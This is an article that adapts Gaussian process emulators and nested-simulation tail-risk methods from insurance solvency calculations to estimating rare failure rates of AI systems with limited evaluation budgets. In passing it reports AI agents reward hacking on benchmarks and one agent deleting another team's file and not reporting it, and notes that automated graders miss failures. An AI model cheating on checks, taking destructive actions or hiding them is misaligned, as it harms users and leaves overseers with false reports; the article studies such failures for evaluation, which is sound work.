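# Gaussian process emulators for estimating rare AI failures: directing a limited evaluation budget to the worst scenarios

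## Nested simulation in insurance and repeated testing of AI systems

A Gaussian process emulator is a statistical model used in place of a simulation that takes too much computation to run as often as needed. An analyst runs the simulation at a limited number of inputs and fits the emulator to the results. The emulator then predicts the output at any other input and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Statisticians first built these emulators for deterministic computer experiments, where the same input always gives the same output. Later work extended them to simulations with random output, such as insurers' risk calculations.

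Testing an AI system is also a problem of that kind. A language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, and an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions with software tools) can do a job properly on one attempt and cheat on the next. An evaluator who wants to know how badly the system behaves in its worst situations has to test many situations repeatedly, and every test costs money. Insurers have had a similar problem for years, and researchers have measured how much an emulator saves them. Whether AI evaluators could expect a similar saving depends on how closely the two problems match.

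### What an insurer has to calculate

The Solvency II Directive requires insurers in the European Union to hold enough capital to survive a very bad year. Under the standard in its preamble (available on EUR-Lex), ruin should occur no more than once in 200 cases, so an insurer should have at least a 99.5% chance of meeting its obligations over the following 12 months. The operative rule is Article 101, reproduced in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor. It requires capital corresponding to the "Value-at-Risk" of the insurer's basic own funds (roughly, assets minus liabilities) at a 99.5% confidence level over one year.

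An insurer can work this out with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, with its own model. *Continuous compliance* (2013) describes the process for a life insurer with its own stochastic model. The insurer simulates one year of interest rates, share prices and other risk factors many times. Each simulated year ends in a state of the economy, called an outer scenario. The insurer then has to value its whole balance sheet in every outer scenario.

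Valuation is the computationally demanding part, because a life insurer's promises run for decades past the end of the year. Under the directive, the insurer must calculate the expected present value of those promises, including any guarantees and options in the contracts. Because of the guarantees, it has to average the cost over possible futures rather than price everything in one average future. Suppose a policy guarantees savers a minimum payout, and the fund is equally likely to end 20 above the guarantee or 20 below it. In the average of these two futures, the fund exactly matches the guarantee and the insurer pays nothing. But the insurer's average cost is 10, because it pays 20 in the bad future and recovers none of it in the good one.

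Risk and Ludkovski (2018), in *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement*, write the value of a scenario as a conditional expectation:

f(z) = E[Y | Z = z]

Here Z is the state of the economy at the end of the year, z is one particular state, and Y is the discounted total of the cash flows that come afterwards. For a realistic portfolio no formula gives f(z). The insurer can only start from z, simulate many possible continuations and take the mean of Y. These continuations are the inner simulations, and the whole arrangement of simulations within simulations is nested simulation. (The two levels use different odds. Outer scenarios follow real-world probabilities, while inner ones follow "risk-neutral" probabilities, an adjusted set under which the average agrees with market prices.)

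In Risk and Ludkovski's example, nested simulation with a thousand outer scenarios and a thousand inner runs for each takes a million simulations. They put the number of outer scenarios in practice at 10,000 to 100,000. The total budget is often only about as large as the number of scenarios, so an even split leaves a handful of runs for each. Accounts differ on how many insurers use plain nested simulation. *Optimized Multi-Level Monte Carlo Parametrization and Antithetic Sampling for Nested Simulations* (2025) describes it as practitioners' standard approach, though a sample-inefficient one. According to *A neural network model for solvency calculations in life insurance* (2020), it is usually infeasible and most insurers approximate. The two most popular approximations are least-squares Monte Carlo, which fits a regression to rough simulated values, and replicating portfolios, which mimic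 the liabilities with a basket of simpler assets.

### VaR and TVaR

From here on, higher values of f(z) are worse. For an insurer, f(z) is a loss, and for an AI system it is a failure rate. Risk and Ludkovski use the opposite sign because their f is the value of a portfolio, which puts their tail at the low end, but the method works the same either way.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the score that only a fraction α of scenarios exceed. Tail value-at-risk (TVaR), which actuaries also call expected shortfall, is the mean score among the worst fraction α. With a finite list of N scenarios, the usual convention is that VaR is the αN-th worst score and TVaR is the mean of the αN worst scores.

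Suppose an insurer's losses in ten scenarios, in millions of euros, are −14, −9, −6, −2, 1, 3, 7, 12, 30 and 60, where a negative loss is a gain. The mean loss is 8.2. With α = 0.2, the tail contains the two worst scenarios, so the VaR is 30 and the TVaR is 45. If the worst loss were 200 instead of 60, the VaR would still be 30, but the TVaR would rise to 115. Solvency II sets α at 0.005, so for an insurer with 10,000 scenarios the VaR is the 50th worst loss, and a TVaR at the same level would be the mean of the worst 50.

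Both quantities describe the tail of f(z), the expected result in each scenario, rather than the single worst inner simulation. One inner run may show a very large loss in an ordinary scenario, which the insurer averages out as noise.

### The same structure in AI evaluation

An evaluator of an AI system also works on two levels. The outer level is a set of prompts or agent tasks. At the inner level, the evaluator repeatedly samples an output for each prompt, or has the agent attempt each task from start to finish (a rollout), and a grader marks each result. The grader is usually automated and is often a language model. If the grade is pass or fail, Y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so f(z) = E[Y | z] is the probability that the system fails on prompt or task z. If the grader scores severity on a scale, f(z) is the mean severity.

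| Insurance | AI evaluation | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|
| Outer scenario: the economy in one year's time | A prompt or agent task | Loosely: an economic state is a list of numbers, a prompt is text |
| Scenario generator fitted to historical data | A test set, or a sample of real use | Loosely: a test set may not resemble real use |
| Inner simulation | One output or rollout, with its grade | Loosely: inner simulations average out to the right value, grades may not |
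| Expected loss in a scenario | Failure probability or mean severity | Closely |
| VaR and TVaR at α = 0.005 | Tail quantile and tail average of the scenario scores | Closely, but no regulation fixes α |

The mismatch in the first row matters most for an emulator, which uses the result at one point to estimate results at nearby points. An economy with interest rates at 2.0% and one with rates at 2.1%, all else equal, should leave an insurer in nearly the same position, so a simulation of one is evidence about the other. Risk and Ludkovski tested their method with two and with six risk factors. Real insurers can have up to hundreds, according to *Optimized Multi-Level Monte Carlo Parametrization and Antithetic Sampling for Nested Simulations*, so real insurance problems can be larger than these test cases. But the risk factors are still numbers, so there is a meaningful distance between two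 economies. Prompts have no such built-in distance. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the text of a request but can reverse its meaning, while two requests with no words in common may get the same reaction from the model.

The other serious mismatch is in the inner runs. As an insurer adds inner simulations, their average converges to f(z), because f(z) is defined as the simulator's expected output. (The insurer's economic model may still be wrong, and sorting noisy averages to find a quantile adds bias, but these are separate problems.) When an evaluator adds graded outputs, the average converges to the rate at which the grader reports failures, which can differ from the true failure rate. If the grader misses one failure in five, the estimate for a task with a true failure rate of 10% will converge to 8%, however many runs the evaluator adds.

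Graders do make such mistakes. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, studies reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks while violating its intent. Efroni notes that detection typically relies on human inspection or language-model judges, both of which can be unreliable, and instead plants exploits in the tasks whose use a program can detect. NIST, the US standards agency, had human reviewers confirm every case of successful cheating it reported from a set of agent transcripts. It still cautions that its review tool may have missed others and that its figures show what the tool detected, not absolute rates.

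The table leaves out another difference. An insurer uses inner simulations only to compute a price, and no policyholder experiences them, so the insurer never cares about an individual path. A rollout is a sample of something that could happen to a user, so the evaluator may care about an individual bad rollout as well as the failure probability they average to.

Insurance and AI testing are more alike in the work needed to set up each scenario. For some insurers, an outer scenario takes substantial work before the first inner run begins, since each new state of the economy can require them to recalibrate several pricing models. Agent evaluations involve similar fixed setup work whenever a new task needs its own software environment, files and checks. This favours repeating existing tasks over building new ones.

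### What a published failure rate leaves out

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The headline score on its reward hacking benchmark is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios sit in 11 environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

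These averages are useful for comparing models, but they do not show which scenarios the failures occur in. Gemini 4 Neon's average of 8.0% means that its cheating rates in the 25 scenarios add up to 2. The model could cheat every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or it could cheat 8% of the time in all of them. The TVaR over the worst two scenarios would be 100% in the first case and 8% in the second, and a company deciding where to let the agent work would want to know which case applies. According to Faisal, Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment. These narrow the search, but the 25 scenarios are spread across 11 environments, so some environments must contain several.

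It is also hard to estimate the tail from a benchmark of this size. The worst 0.5% of 25 scenarios is an eighth of a scenario. An evaluator needs 200 scenarios for that tail to contain even one, and 10,000 for it to contain the 50 that an insurer would have. At five rollouts each, 10,000 scenarios require 50,000 rollouts. Even then, five rollouts per scenario is very few, because an agent that cheats on a task one time in five will show no cheating in about a third of all batches of five. Even the average is uncertain at the present scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% around that score.

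### Why an emulator might help

Most of those 50,000 rollouts would go to scenarios that do not affect the answer. In the ten-scenario example above, the estimates of the eight milder losses could each be off by several million euros and the VaR would still be 30, as long as none of them exceeded 30. Risk and Ludkovski estimate that about 99% of outer scenarios are irrelevant to an insurer's tail calculation in this way, but nobody knows beforehand which ones they are.

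The analyst first fits an emulator to a small number of runs spread across the scenarios. The emulator predicts the score of every scenario, including those with no runs yet, and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The analyst can then skip the scenarios that are almost certainly mild, send the next runs to those that may belong in the tail, and refit the emulator with the new results.

Faster substitutes for the full simulation are already familiar in insurance. *Approximation of stochastic insurer balance-sheet results using signatures of economic scenarios* (2026) fits a surrogate (a regression, not a Gaussian process) to a small number of full balance-sheet runs and then applies it to 10,000 further scenarios. The surrogate's average error over those scenarios was statistically indistinguishable from zero. That is good enough for estimating a mean, which was the paper's purpose,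 but it would not be good enough for estimating a VaR at the 99.5% level, because a surrogate can be right on average over 10,000 scenarios and badly wrong in the 50 that determine the VaR.

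## Choosing the tail quantity, and what uniform sampling gets wrong

There are at least four ways to summarize how often an AI system fails, and their results can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. For example, in a test set of 10,000 tasks, an agent might never fail on 9,900, fail 10% of the time on 60, and fail half the time on the other 40. With α = 0.005, the Solvency II level, the tail consists of the 50 worst tasks.

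| Target | Definition | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | Mean of f(z) over all scenarios | 0.26% |
| Tail quantile (VaR) | Score of the 50th worst scenario | 10% |
| Tail average (TVaR) | Mean score of the 50 worst scenarios | 42% |
| Worst score among n queries | Highest f(z) among n scenarios drawn at random | Varies; for n = 1,000 it is 50% in 98% of draws |

The worst score among n queries depends on luck as well as on n. With only 100 queries, it is 50% in about a third of draws, 10% in slightly fewer, and zero in the rest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this maximum with the tail quantile at α = 1/n, which is closely related but not equal to it. If scores vary continuously, the highest of n random scores lies above that quantile about 63% of the time.

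Jones and colleagues also define an "aggregate risk", the chance that at least one of n queries produces a failure when the model answers each query once. For queries drawn at random, this depends only on the overall failure rate. In the example, 1,000 queries produce at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0026)^1000, or about 93%.

An evaluator who wants to know how many incidents to expect needs only the overall rate. The tail quantities matter to someone deciding where the system is safe to use. For pass/fail grades, the tail average is probably better than the quantile, which can miss a small group of very bad scenarios. If the 60 milder tasks in the example never failed, the quantile would drop to zero while the tail average would still be 40%.

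### The overall rate does not need repeated runs

Suppose an evaluator draws N scenarios at random, runs each one once and counts the failures. The share of failures is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate, because a run in a random scenario fails with probability equal to the mean of f(z). With r runs per scenario the estimate is still unbiased, and its variance is

Var[f(Z)] / N + E[σ²(Z)] / (N r)

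where σ²(Z) is the run-to-run variance within a scenario. If the total number of runs, N × r, is fixed, the noise from individual runs contributes the same amount however the evaluator divides them. The contribution from differences between scenarios shrinks as N grows. Unless new scenarios are expensive to set up, the best plan is to run as many as possible once each.

Repeats have a different use when the scenarios are a fixed list. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task would agree, one run per task would give the exact average, but the evaluator can't know that they would. With a budget of 1,100 outputs, the paper's method runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, then uses the number of disagreements to calculate a confidence interval. These intervals were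 narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

Running each prompt more times can reveal many more prompts that sometimes fail, even when the overall failure rate barely changes. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested two small open models on the 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, running each prompt five times in one experiment and 150 times in another. The unsafe-response rate of Qwen 2.5 7B was 7.50% with five runs and 7.54% with 150, and that of Gemma 3n E4B was 0.63% both times. But the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554 for Qwen and from 84 to 290 for Gemma.

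Five runs can also make a prompt look much worse than it is. Each of those 84 Gemma prompts produced at least one failure in five runs, so its observed failure rate was at least 20%. Eight of them then produced no failures in 150 runs.

Most safety benchmarks don't even use five runs. The usual number is one to three per prompt, according to Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, who found that models with similar scores on a shallow test could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. (The shallow test used a temperature of zero, which keeps outputs nearly constant, and some of the deeper tests used higher temperatures, so the number of runs may not explain the whole difference.)

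### The tail quantile does

With one run per scenario, every observed score is 0 or 1. In the example at the start of this section, 10,000 single runs would produce about 26 failures, so the 50th worst observed score would be 0, although the true quantile is 10%. The quantile of raw pass/fail outcomes is 0 when fewer than a fraction α of the runs fail and 1 otherwise, so it shows only which side of α the failure rate is on.

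The tail average of the same raw outcomes would be about 26/50, or 52%, against a true value of 42%. Evaluators can still use single runs to estimate an upper limit on the true tail average. Scores cannot be negative, so the worst scenarios cannot contribute more than the overall rate, and the true tail average can be at most the overall rate divided by α. This limit is only informative when failures are rarer than α. At the 0.8% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored on Gray Swan's benchmark, the limit would be 160%.

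So the evaluator has to repeat runs, but a moderate number of repeats produces a large error in the other direction. Suppose that all 10,000 scenarios fail with probability 0.01. No scenario is worse than any other, so the tail quantile, the tail average and the overall rate are all 1%. The evaluator gives each scenario 10 runs, which makes 100,000 in total. The chance that a scenario shows two or more failures is

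1 − 0.99^10 − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9 ≈ 0.0043

About 43 scenarios will therefore show two or more failures, and about 914 will show exactly one. The 50th worst sample average is usually 0.1, ten times the true value. About one time in seven, it is 0.2 because 50 or more scenarios show at least two failures. The raw tail average is about 0.19. From the same 100,000 runs, the evaluator could estimate the overall failure rate with a standard error of only 0.03 percentage points.

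Each scenario's average is unbiased on its own. The error comes from picking out the highest averages, which in this case are high only through bad luck. More runs reduce the error slowly. With 1,000 runs per scenario, or ten million in total, the 50th highest average would still be about 1.9%.

The tail average can only be biased upwards. If the evaluator knew which 50 scenarios were truly the worst, the mean of their noisy averages would be an unbiased estimate. The 50 highest noisy averages have a mean at least as large as that, whatever the noise distribution. The quantile can be biased either way, as in the two examples above, and Risk and Ludkovski cite work by Kim and Hardy showing that the direction depends on the details of the problem.

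### How large the bias is

Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, worked out the size of this bias for uniform nested simulation when the number of runs per scenario is large. Let g be the probability density of the true scenario scores, q their tail quantile, and σ²(q) the variance of a single run in scenarios whose score is q. The average of r runs of a scenario equals its true score plus an error e with mean zero and variance σ²/r.

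Start with a fixed cutoff u. Errors push some scenarios from below the cutoff to above it and others the opposite way. If the error were the same number e everywhere, the share of scenarios above the cutoff would grow by the share with true scores between u − e and u, which is approximately

e g(u) − ½ e² g′(u)

Now average over the possible errors. The term e g(u) disappears because the mean error is zero, and e² becomes σ²/r. What remains is −σ² g′(u)/(2r). If the variance depends on the score, it has to go inside the derivative:

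P(sample average > u) − P(true score > u) ≈ −(1/(2r)) d/du [g(u) σ²(u)]

With the cutoff at the true quantile q, this is the excess share of scenarios that appear to be in the tail. To bring the share back to α, the cutoff has to move. Raising it by a small amount removes g(q) times that amount, so the estimated quantile shifts by about

−[1 / (2r g(q))] d/dq [g(q) σ²(q)]

The shift is usually upwards because most distributions thin out in the tail. More scenarios lie just below the cutoff than just above it, so noise moves more scenarios up across the cutoff than down. Noise variance that rises with the score counteracts this shift, because the scenarios above the cutoff are then noisier than those below.

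The formula is easy to check when the true scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise is normal with constant variance σ². The slope of the normal density is g′(q) = −q g(q), so the predicted shift is qσ²/(2r). The sample averages are normal with variance 1 + σ²/r, so their exact quantile is q√(1 + σ²/r). For small σ²/r this is about q + qσ²/(2r), which matches the prediction. With α = 0.005, σ² = 4 and 10 runs per scenario, the true quantile is 2.58, the exact quantile of the averages is 3.05, and the formula gives 3.09.

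For the tail average, the same expansion gives an upward shift of g(q)σ²(q)/(2αr). (The formula printed in the 2008 paper lacks the α, but both its own intermediate steps and the normal example require it.)

Insurance simulations also show errors that shrink roughly in proportion to 1/r. In an option portfolio that Risk and Ludkovski tested with 10,000 scenarios, the true VaR was a loss of 4,052. Uniform simulation had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 6,578 with one run per scenario, 760 with 10 runs and 92 with 100. Each tenfold increase in runs cut the error by a factor of eight or nine. Purely random error would have fallen by a factor of about three, so most of the error was probably bias.

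### Why the formula fails for a few pass/fail runs

The derivation requires smooth distributions and noise that is small compared with the distance over which g changes. Pass/fail runs with rare failures break both conditions. Ten runs can only produce averages in steps of 10%, so a scenario with a true score of 0.5% will be measured as either 0 or at least 10%. In the example where every scenario fails 1% of the time, the true scores are all identical, so they have no density g to put in the formula.

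A smoother example shows how many runs the formula needs. Suppose failure probabilities follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1%, so most scenarios are very safe and a few are several times worse than average. The true tail quantile at α = 0.005 is 0.53%. For a pass/fail grade, the variance of one run is q(1 − q), which is close to q here. The formula then predicts an upward shift of about 2.15/r.

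| Runs per scenario | Quantile of the sample averages, with very many scenarios | Prediction of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 22% |
| 100 | 2% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.74% |
| 10,000 | 0.55% | 0.55% |

The formula becomes accurate at around 1,000 runs per scenario, when a scenario at the quantile fails about five times. Even then, the estimate is about a third too high. With 10 or 100 runs, both the estimate and the formula are too far off to use. As a rule of thumb, an evaluator needs several times 1/q runs per scenario for uniform sampling to give a sensible estimate of a failure probability of q.

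Jones and colleagues also needed many samples when they estimated failure probabilities by repeated sampling. They drew 100 outputs per query, and 500 where fewer than ten queries had produced any failures after the first 100. They described the amount of computation this took as a practical challenge, and for most of their experiments they used measures that needed less, such as the probability of one specific harmful output.

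### Having too few scenarios

Repeating runs does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios and α = 0.005, the tail holds five. The number of sampled scenarios beyond the population's true quantile is random, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.2. An unlucky evaluator might draw one or two of them, or nine. Even if every scenario's score were known exactly, the fifth-worst score could still be a poor estimate of the population's tail quantile.

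Gordy and Juneja give the variance from this source as approximately

α(1 − α) / [(N + 2) g(q)²]

The formula for the standard error does not include the number of runs. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, the standard error is 0.15 with 1,000 scenarios and 0.05 with 10,000. The error is larger where the tail is thin, because g(q) is small there.

Whether this error matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Risk and Ludkovski treat the scenario list as fixed, because insurers typically receive it from a separate scenario generator. Their target is the 50th worst of those 10,000 scenarios, so it involves no outer sampling error. An evaluator who reports the tail of a particular benchmark can do the same. But an evaluator who describes the tail of real use has to count the error from sampling scenarios, which no allocation of runs can reduce, with or without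 an emulator.

### Splitting a fixed budget

In nested simulation, too few scenarios lead to high variance and too few runs lead to bias (*Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method*, 2020). When the evaluator can choose both numbers, spending more of the budget on reducing one error leaves less for reducing the other.

Suppose that the variance from sampling scenarios is a/N and the bias is b/r, for some constants a and b, and that the evaluator can afford B runs, so N = B/r. The mean squared error is then

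a r / B + b² / r²

This is smallest when r = (2b²B/a)^(1/3). The best number of runs per scenario therefore grows as the cube root of the budget, and the number of scenarios grows as B^(2/3). With eight times the budget, the evaluator should use twice as many runs per scenario and four times as many scenarios. In a normally distributed example from Gordy and Juneja, where the target was the probability of a large loss, the best split of 1,024 runs was about 165 scenarios with six runs each.

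Even with the best split, the estimate converges slowly. Its RMSE falls with the cube root of the budget, so halving the RMSE takes eight times as many runs, compared with four times as many for the error in the overall failure rate.

Gordy and Juneja argued that nested simulation often needs only a small number of inner runs per scenario, but much of their reason does not apply to AI evaluation. A bank's portfolio contains many positions, and if the simulation prices each one independently, the pricing errors largely cancel in the total. In their example, the best number of runs per scenario was about 23 for a portfolio of 100 positions, but under two when the portfolio and the budget were both ten times as large. A pass/fail rollout returns only a single 0 or 1, so the only way to average out its noise is to run the task again or use information from other tasks.

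### Jackknife and bootstrap corrections

If the bias is close to b/r, an analyst can cancel most of it without knowing b. In its simplest form, the jackknife divides each scenario's runs into two halves. An estimate from all the runs has a bias of b/r, and an estimate from one half has a bias of 2b/r. Doubling the full estimate and subtracting the average of the two half-estimates therefore cancels the b/r term.

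Gordy and Juneja tested the jackknife on a loss with a true probability of 1%, using 32 runs per scenario. It reduced the bias from +0.09 percentage points to −0.003. But it also raised the standard deviation of each scenario's contribution from 0.104 to 0.128, so the analyst would need about 50% more scenarios to keep the random error the same. Dividing the runs into 32 parts instead of two removed slightly more bias but raised the standard deviation to 0.606, and they recommend using two parts.

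To estimate the bias, the bootstrap treats the observed averages as if they were the true scores. The analyst draws new runs at random from the old ones within each scenario and recalculates the quantile. The new quantile minus the original one estimates the bias, which the analyst then subtracts from the original quantile.

The jackknife and bootstrap corrections both work when the bias behaves smoothly, but they go badly wrong for the 10,000 scenarios that all fail 1% of the time. With all 10 runs, the estimated quantile is usually 0.1. With five runs, about 490 scenarios have at least one failure but only about 10 have two, so each half-estimate is one failure in five, or 0.2. The jackknife gives 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0. The bootstrap does even worse. After resampling, about 64 of the roughly 914 scenarios with one failure in ten have three or more, as do about 14 of those that started with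 two or more. The resampled quantile is therefore 0.3, the estimated bias is 0.2, and the corrected failure probability is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1.

Yet the original counts are strong evidence that these scenarios are alike. If every scenario had a 1% failure rate, we would expect the counts we saw, about 9,044 scenarios with no failures, 914 with one and 43 with more. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) describes a method that uses such evidence. With t runs per scenario, it estimates the first t moments of the score distribution (the mean score, the mean squared score and so on). For instance, the share of scenarios that fail in both of two runs estimates the mean squared score. The method then reconstructs the distribution from these moments, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

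That error is the average distance by which the reconstructed scores would have to move to match the true ones, and a small tail barely affects an average. Moving 50 of 10,000 scenarios from a failure probability of 0% to 100% changes it by only 0.005, so a guarantee of order 1/10 from ten runs gives almost no information about the worst 0.5%. The method also uses only the counts and ignores what the scenarios contain, so it cannot distinguish which of two scenarios with no observed failures is more likely to belong in the tail.

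## Fitting a Gaussian process to noisy scenario averages

A task with no observed failures is a better candidate for the tail if it closely resembles three tasks that often fail than if its neighbours are all safe. A Gaussian process turns this reasoning into a calculation, but it requires the evaluator to describe each scenario with numbers, as insurers do with economic states.

### The prior and the kernel

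A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here the function is f, and f(z) is the score of scenario z. The analyst starts with a prior, which describes which functions are plausible before any runs. The scores of any finite group of scenarios have a joint normal distribution, so the analyst only has to specify means and covariances. The prior mean μ is the score the analyst expects, and is often the same for all scenarios. The kernel C(z, z′) is the prior covariance between the scores of scenarios z and z′.

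Risk and Ludkovski mainly use a kernel called Matérn-5/2. If d numbers describe each scenario, the kernel is

C(z, z′) = σ² × g(|z₁ − z′₁|; θ₁) × … × g(|z_d − z′_d|; θ_d)

g(h; θ) = (1 + √5 h/θ + 5h²/(3θ²)) exp(−√5 h/θ)

Here σ is the prior standard deviation of a score, and g is the correlation between the scores of two scenarios that differ by h in one input. Each input has its own length-scale θ, roughly the distance over which the score can change substantially. The correlation is 0.83 at half a length-scale, 0.52 at one, 0.14 at two and 0.03 at three.

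If the length-scale for interest rates is one percentage point, the two economies compared earlier, with rates of 2.0% and 2.1%, have a correlation of 0.99. With rates of 2% and 4%, the correlation is only 0.14. The correlations for each input multiply, so two scenarios that are half a length-scale apart in each of six inputs have a correlation of 0.83⁶, or about 0.32.

The analyst usually estimates μ, σ and the length-scales by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. If an input has no effect on the score, its estimated length-scale should be very long, so that input barely changes the emulator's predictions.

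The main alternative is the Gaussian kernel, g(h; θ) = exp(−h²/(2θ²)), which assumes a smoother function. The choice made little difference in Risk and Ludkovski's option portfolio, where the true VaR was 4,052 and the RMSE was 58 with the Matérn kernel and 68 with the Gaussian.

### The posterior

Suppose the evaluator has run n distinct scenarios, with rᵢ runs of scenario zᵢ and an average result of ȳᵢ. The model treats each average as the true score plus noise:

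ȳᵢ = f(zᵢ) + εᵢ, where εᵢ has mean 0 and variance τ²(zᵢ)/rᵢ

(τ²(z) is the run-to-run variance, which the bias formulas above called σ²(z). From here on, σ² is the prior variance of a score.)

If the noise is normal, the updated distribution of f(z), called the posterior, is also normal. Its mean m(z) and variance s²(z) are

m(z) = μ + c(z) (C + Δ)⁻¹ (ȳ − μ)

s²(z) = C(z, z) − c(z) (C + Δ)⁻¹ c(z)ᵀ

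The formula for the mean is easiest to read from right to left. The vector ȳ − μ lists how far each average is from the prior mean. The n × n matrix C holds the prior covariances between the scenarios that have been run, and Δ is a diagonal matrix of their noise variances τ²(zᵢ)/rᵢ. Multiplying by the inverse of C + Δ gives less weight to noisy averages and avoids counting the same evidence twice when several scenarios are similar. The vector c(z) holds the covariances between z and each of the run scenarios, so z's estimate moves most when closely related scenarios have averages far from the prior mean.

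The posterior variance is the prior variance C(z, z) minus the part explained by the runs. With the kernel and noise variances fixed, it doesn't depend on the averages ȳ, so the analyst can calculate how much a planned batch of runs would reduce the uncertainty before running it.

The variance s²(z) covers only uncertainty about the scenario's score. To predict the result of one more run, the analyst must add τ²(z). The formula also treats the estimated kernel as exact, so s²(z) can be too small when the analyst estimated the length-scales from little data.

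### A two-scenario example

Suppose two similar agent tasks, A and B, each have a prior mean failure rate of 0.02 and a prior standard deviation of 0.05, and the prior correlation between their failure rates is 0.8. Each prior variance is then 0.05² = 0.0025, and the covariance is 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.002.

The evaluator runs A 20 times and sees four failures, an average of 0.2. B has no runs. Using the observed rate, the noise variance of A's average is 0.2 × 0.8 / 20 = 0.008. With only one scenario run, C + Δ is a single number, 0.0025 + 0.008 = 0.0105, and the estimates are

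m(A) = 0.02 + (0.0025 / 0.0105) × (0.2 − 0.02) ≈ 0.063

m(B) = 0.02 + (0.002 / 0.0105) × (0.2 − 0.02) ≈ 0.054

A's estimate moves only 24% of the way from the prior mean to the observed average, an effect called shrinkage. Under these assumptions, a true rate of 0.2 would be 3.6 prior standard deviations above the mean, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.09, so the model treats most of the gap as noise. B's estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.054 even though B has not been run, because the model also uses A's result to estimate B.

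If A keeps failing 20% of the time, more runs change both estimates:

| Runs of A | Estimate for A | Standard deviation for A | Estimate for B | Standard deviation for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.063 | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.046 |
| 200 | 0.156 | 0.025 | 0.129 | 0.036 |
| No limit | 0.200 | 0 | 0.164 | 0.030 |

However many times the evaluator runs A, B's standard deviation cannot fall below 0.03. To learn more about B, the evaluator has to run B or another scenario related to it.

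Now suppose the evaluator also runs B 20 times and again sees four failures. Both estimates rise to 0.085. Adding the separate effects of A's runs and B's runs on A's estimate would give 0.097. The matrix inverse lowers this because A and B are correlated, so their results are partly the same evidence.

Shrinkage counteracts the selection error that comes from sampling uniformly and then picking the scenarios with the highest raw averages. It pulls estimates based on a few unlucky runs back towards the prior mean, while leaving averages based on many runs mostly unchanged. But it also pulls the estimate for a truly bad scenario with few runs towards the mean, especially if that scenario has no bad neighbours.

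How far an estimate shrinks depends heavily on the noise variance. The analyst calculated 0.008 from A's observed failure rate. Using the prior mean of 0.02 instead would have given a noise variance of 0.02 × 0.98 / 20 = 0.00098 and an estimate of 0.149 for A. A calculation designed for pass/fail data, using a beta prior with the same mean and standard deviation, gives 0.154. So 0.063 correctly follows from the normal model as specified, but it is a poor estimate of A's failure rate.

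### Estimating the noise variance

Nobody knows τ²(z) in advance. The simplest solution is to estimate it separately in each scenario. Ankenman, Nelson and Staum (2010), in *Stochastic Kriging for Simulation Metamodeling*, extended Gaussian process prediction, also known as kriging, to random simulations. In stochastic kriging, the analyst fills Δ with each scenario's sample variance divided by its number of runs:

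τ̂²(zᵢ) = [1/(rᵢ − 1)] × Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)²

where yᵢⱼ is the result of run j in scenario i.

This formula needs at least two runs per scenario, and in practice many more. According to *Chapter 10 Heteroskedasticity* in Gramacy's textbook, Ankenman and colleagues recommend at least ten. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate. If the noise is normal, the standard error of the sample variance is 47% of the true variance with ten runs and still 14% with 100.

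Pass/fail grades cause a worse problem. A scenario that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all of its first ten runs. If it does, its sample variance is zero, so the emulator treats the observed failure rate of 0% as exact. In the earlier example, where all 10,000 scenarios fail 1% of the time and receive ten runs each, this would happen to about 9,044 of them.

Sample variances are also unavailable for scenarios with no runs. Ankenman and colleagues suggested filling these gaps by fitting a second Gaussian process to the sample variances, but this adds a separate step, and errors in the sample variances carry over into the second fit.

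Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski (2016), in *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments*, estimate the scores and noise variances together. They assume that the noise changes gradually between scenarios, as the scores do, so neighbouring scenarios can share information about it. Their model gives each distinct scenario an adjustable value δᵢ and smooths these values to get the log-variances:

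log λ = C_g (C_g + g R⁻¹)⁻¹ δ

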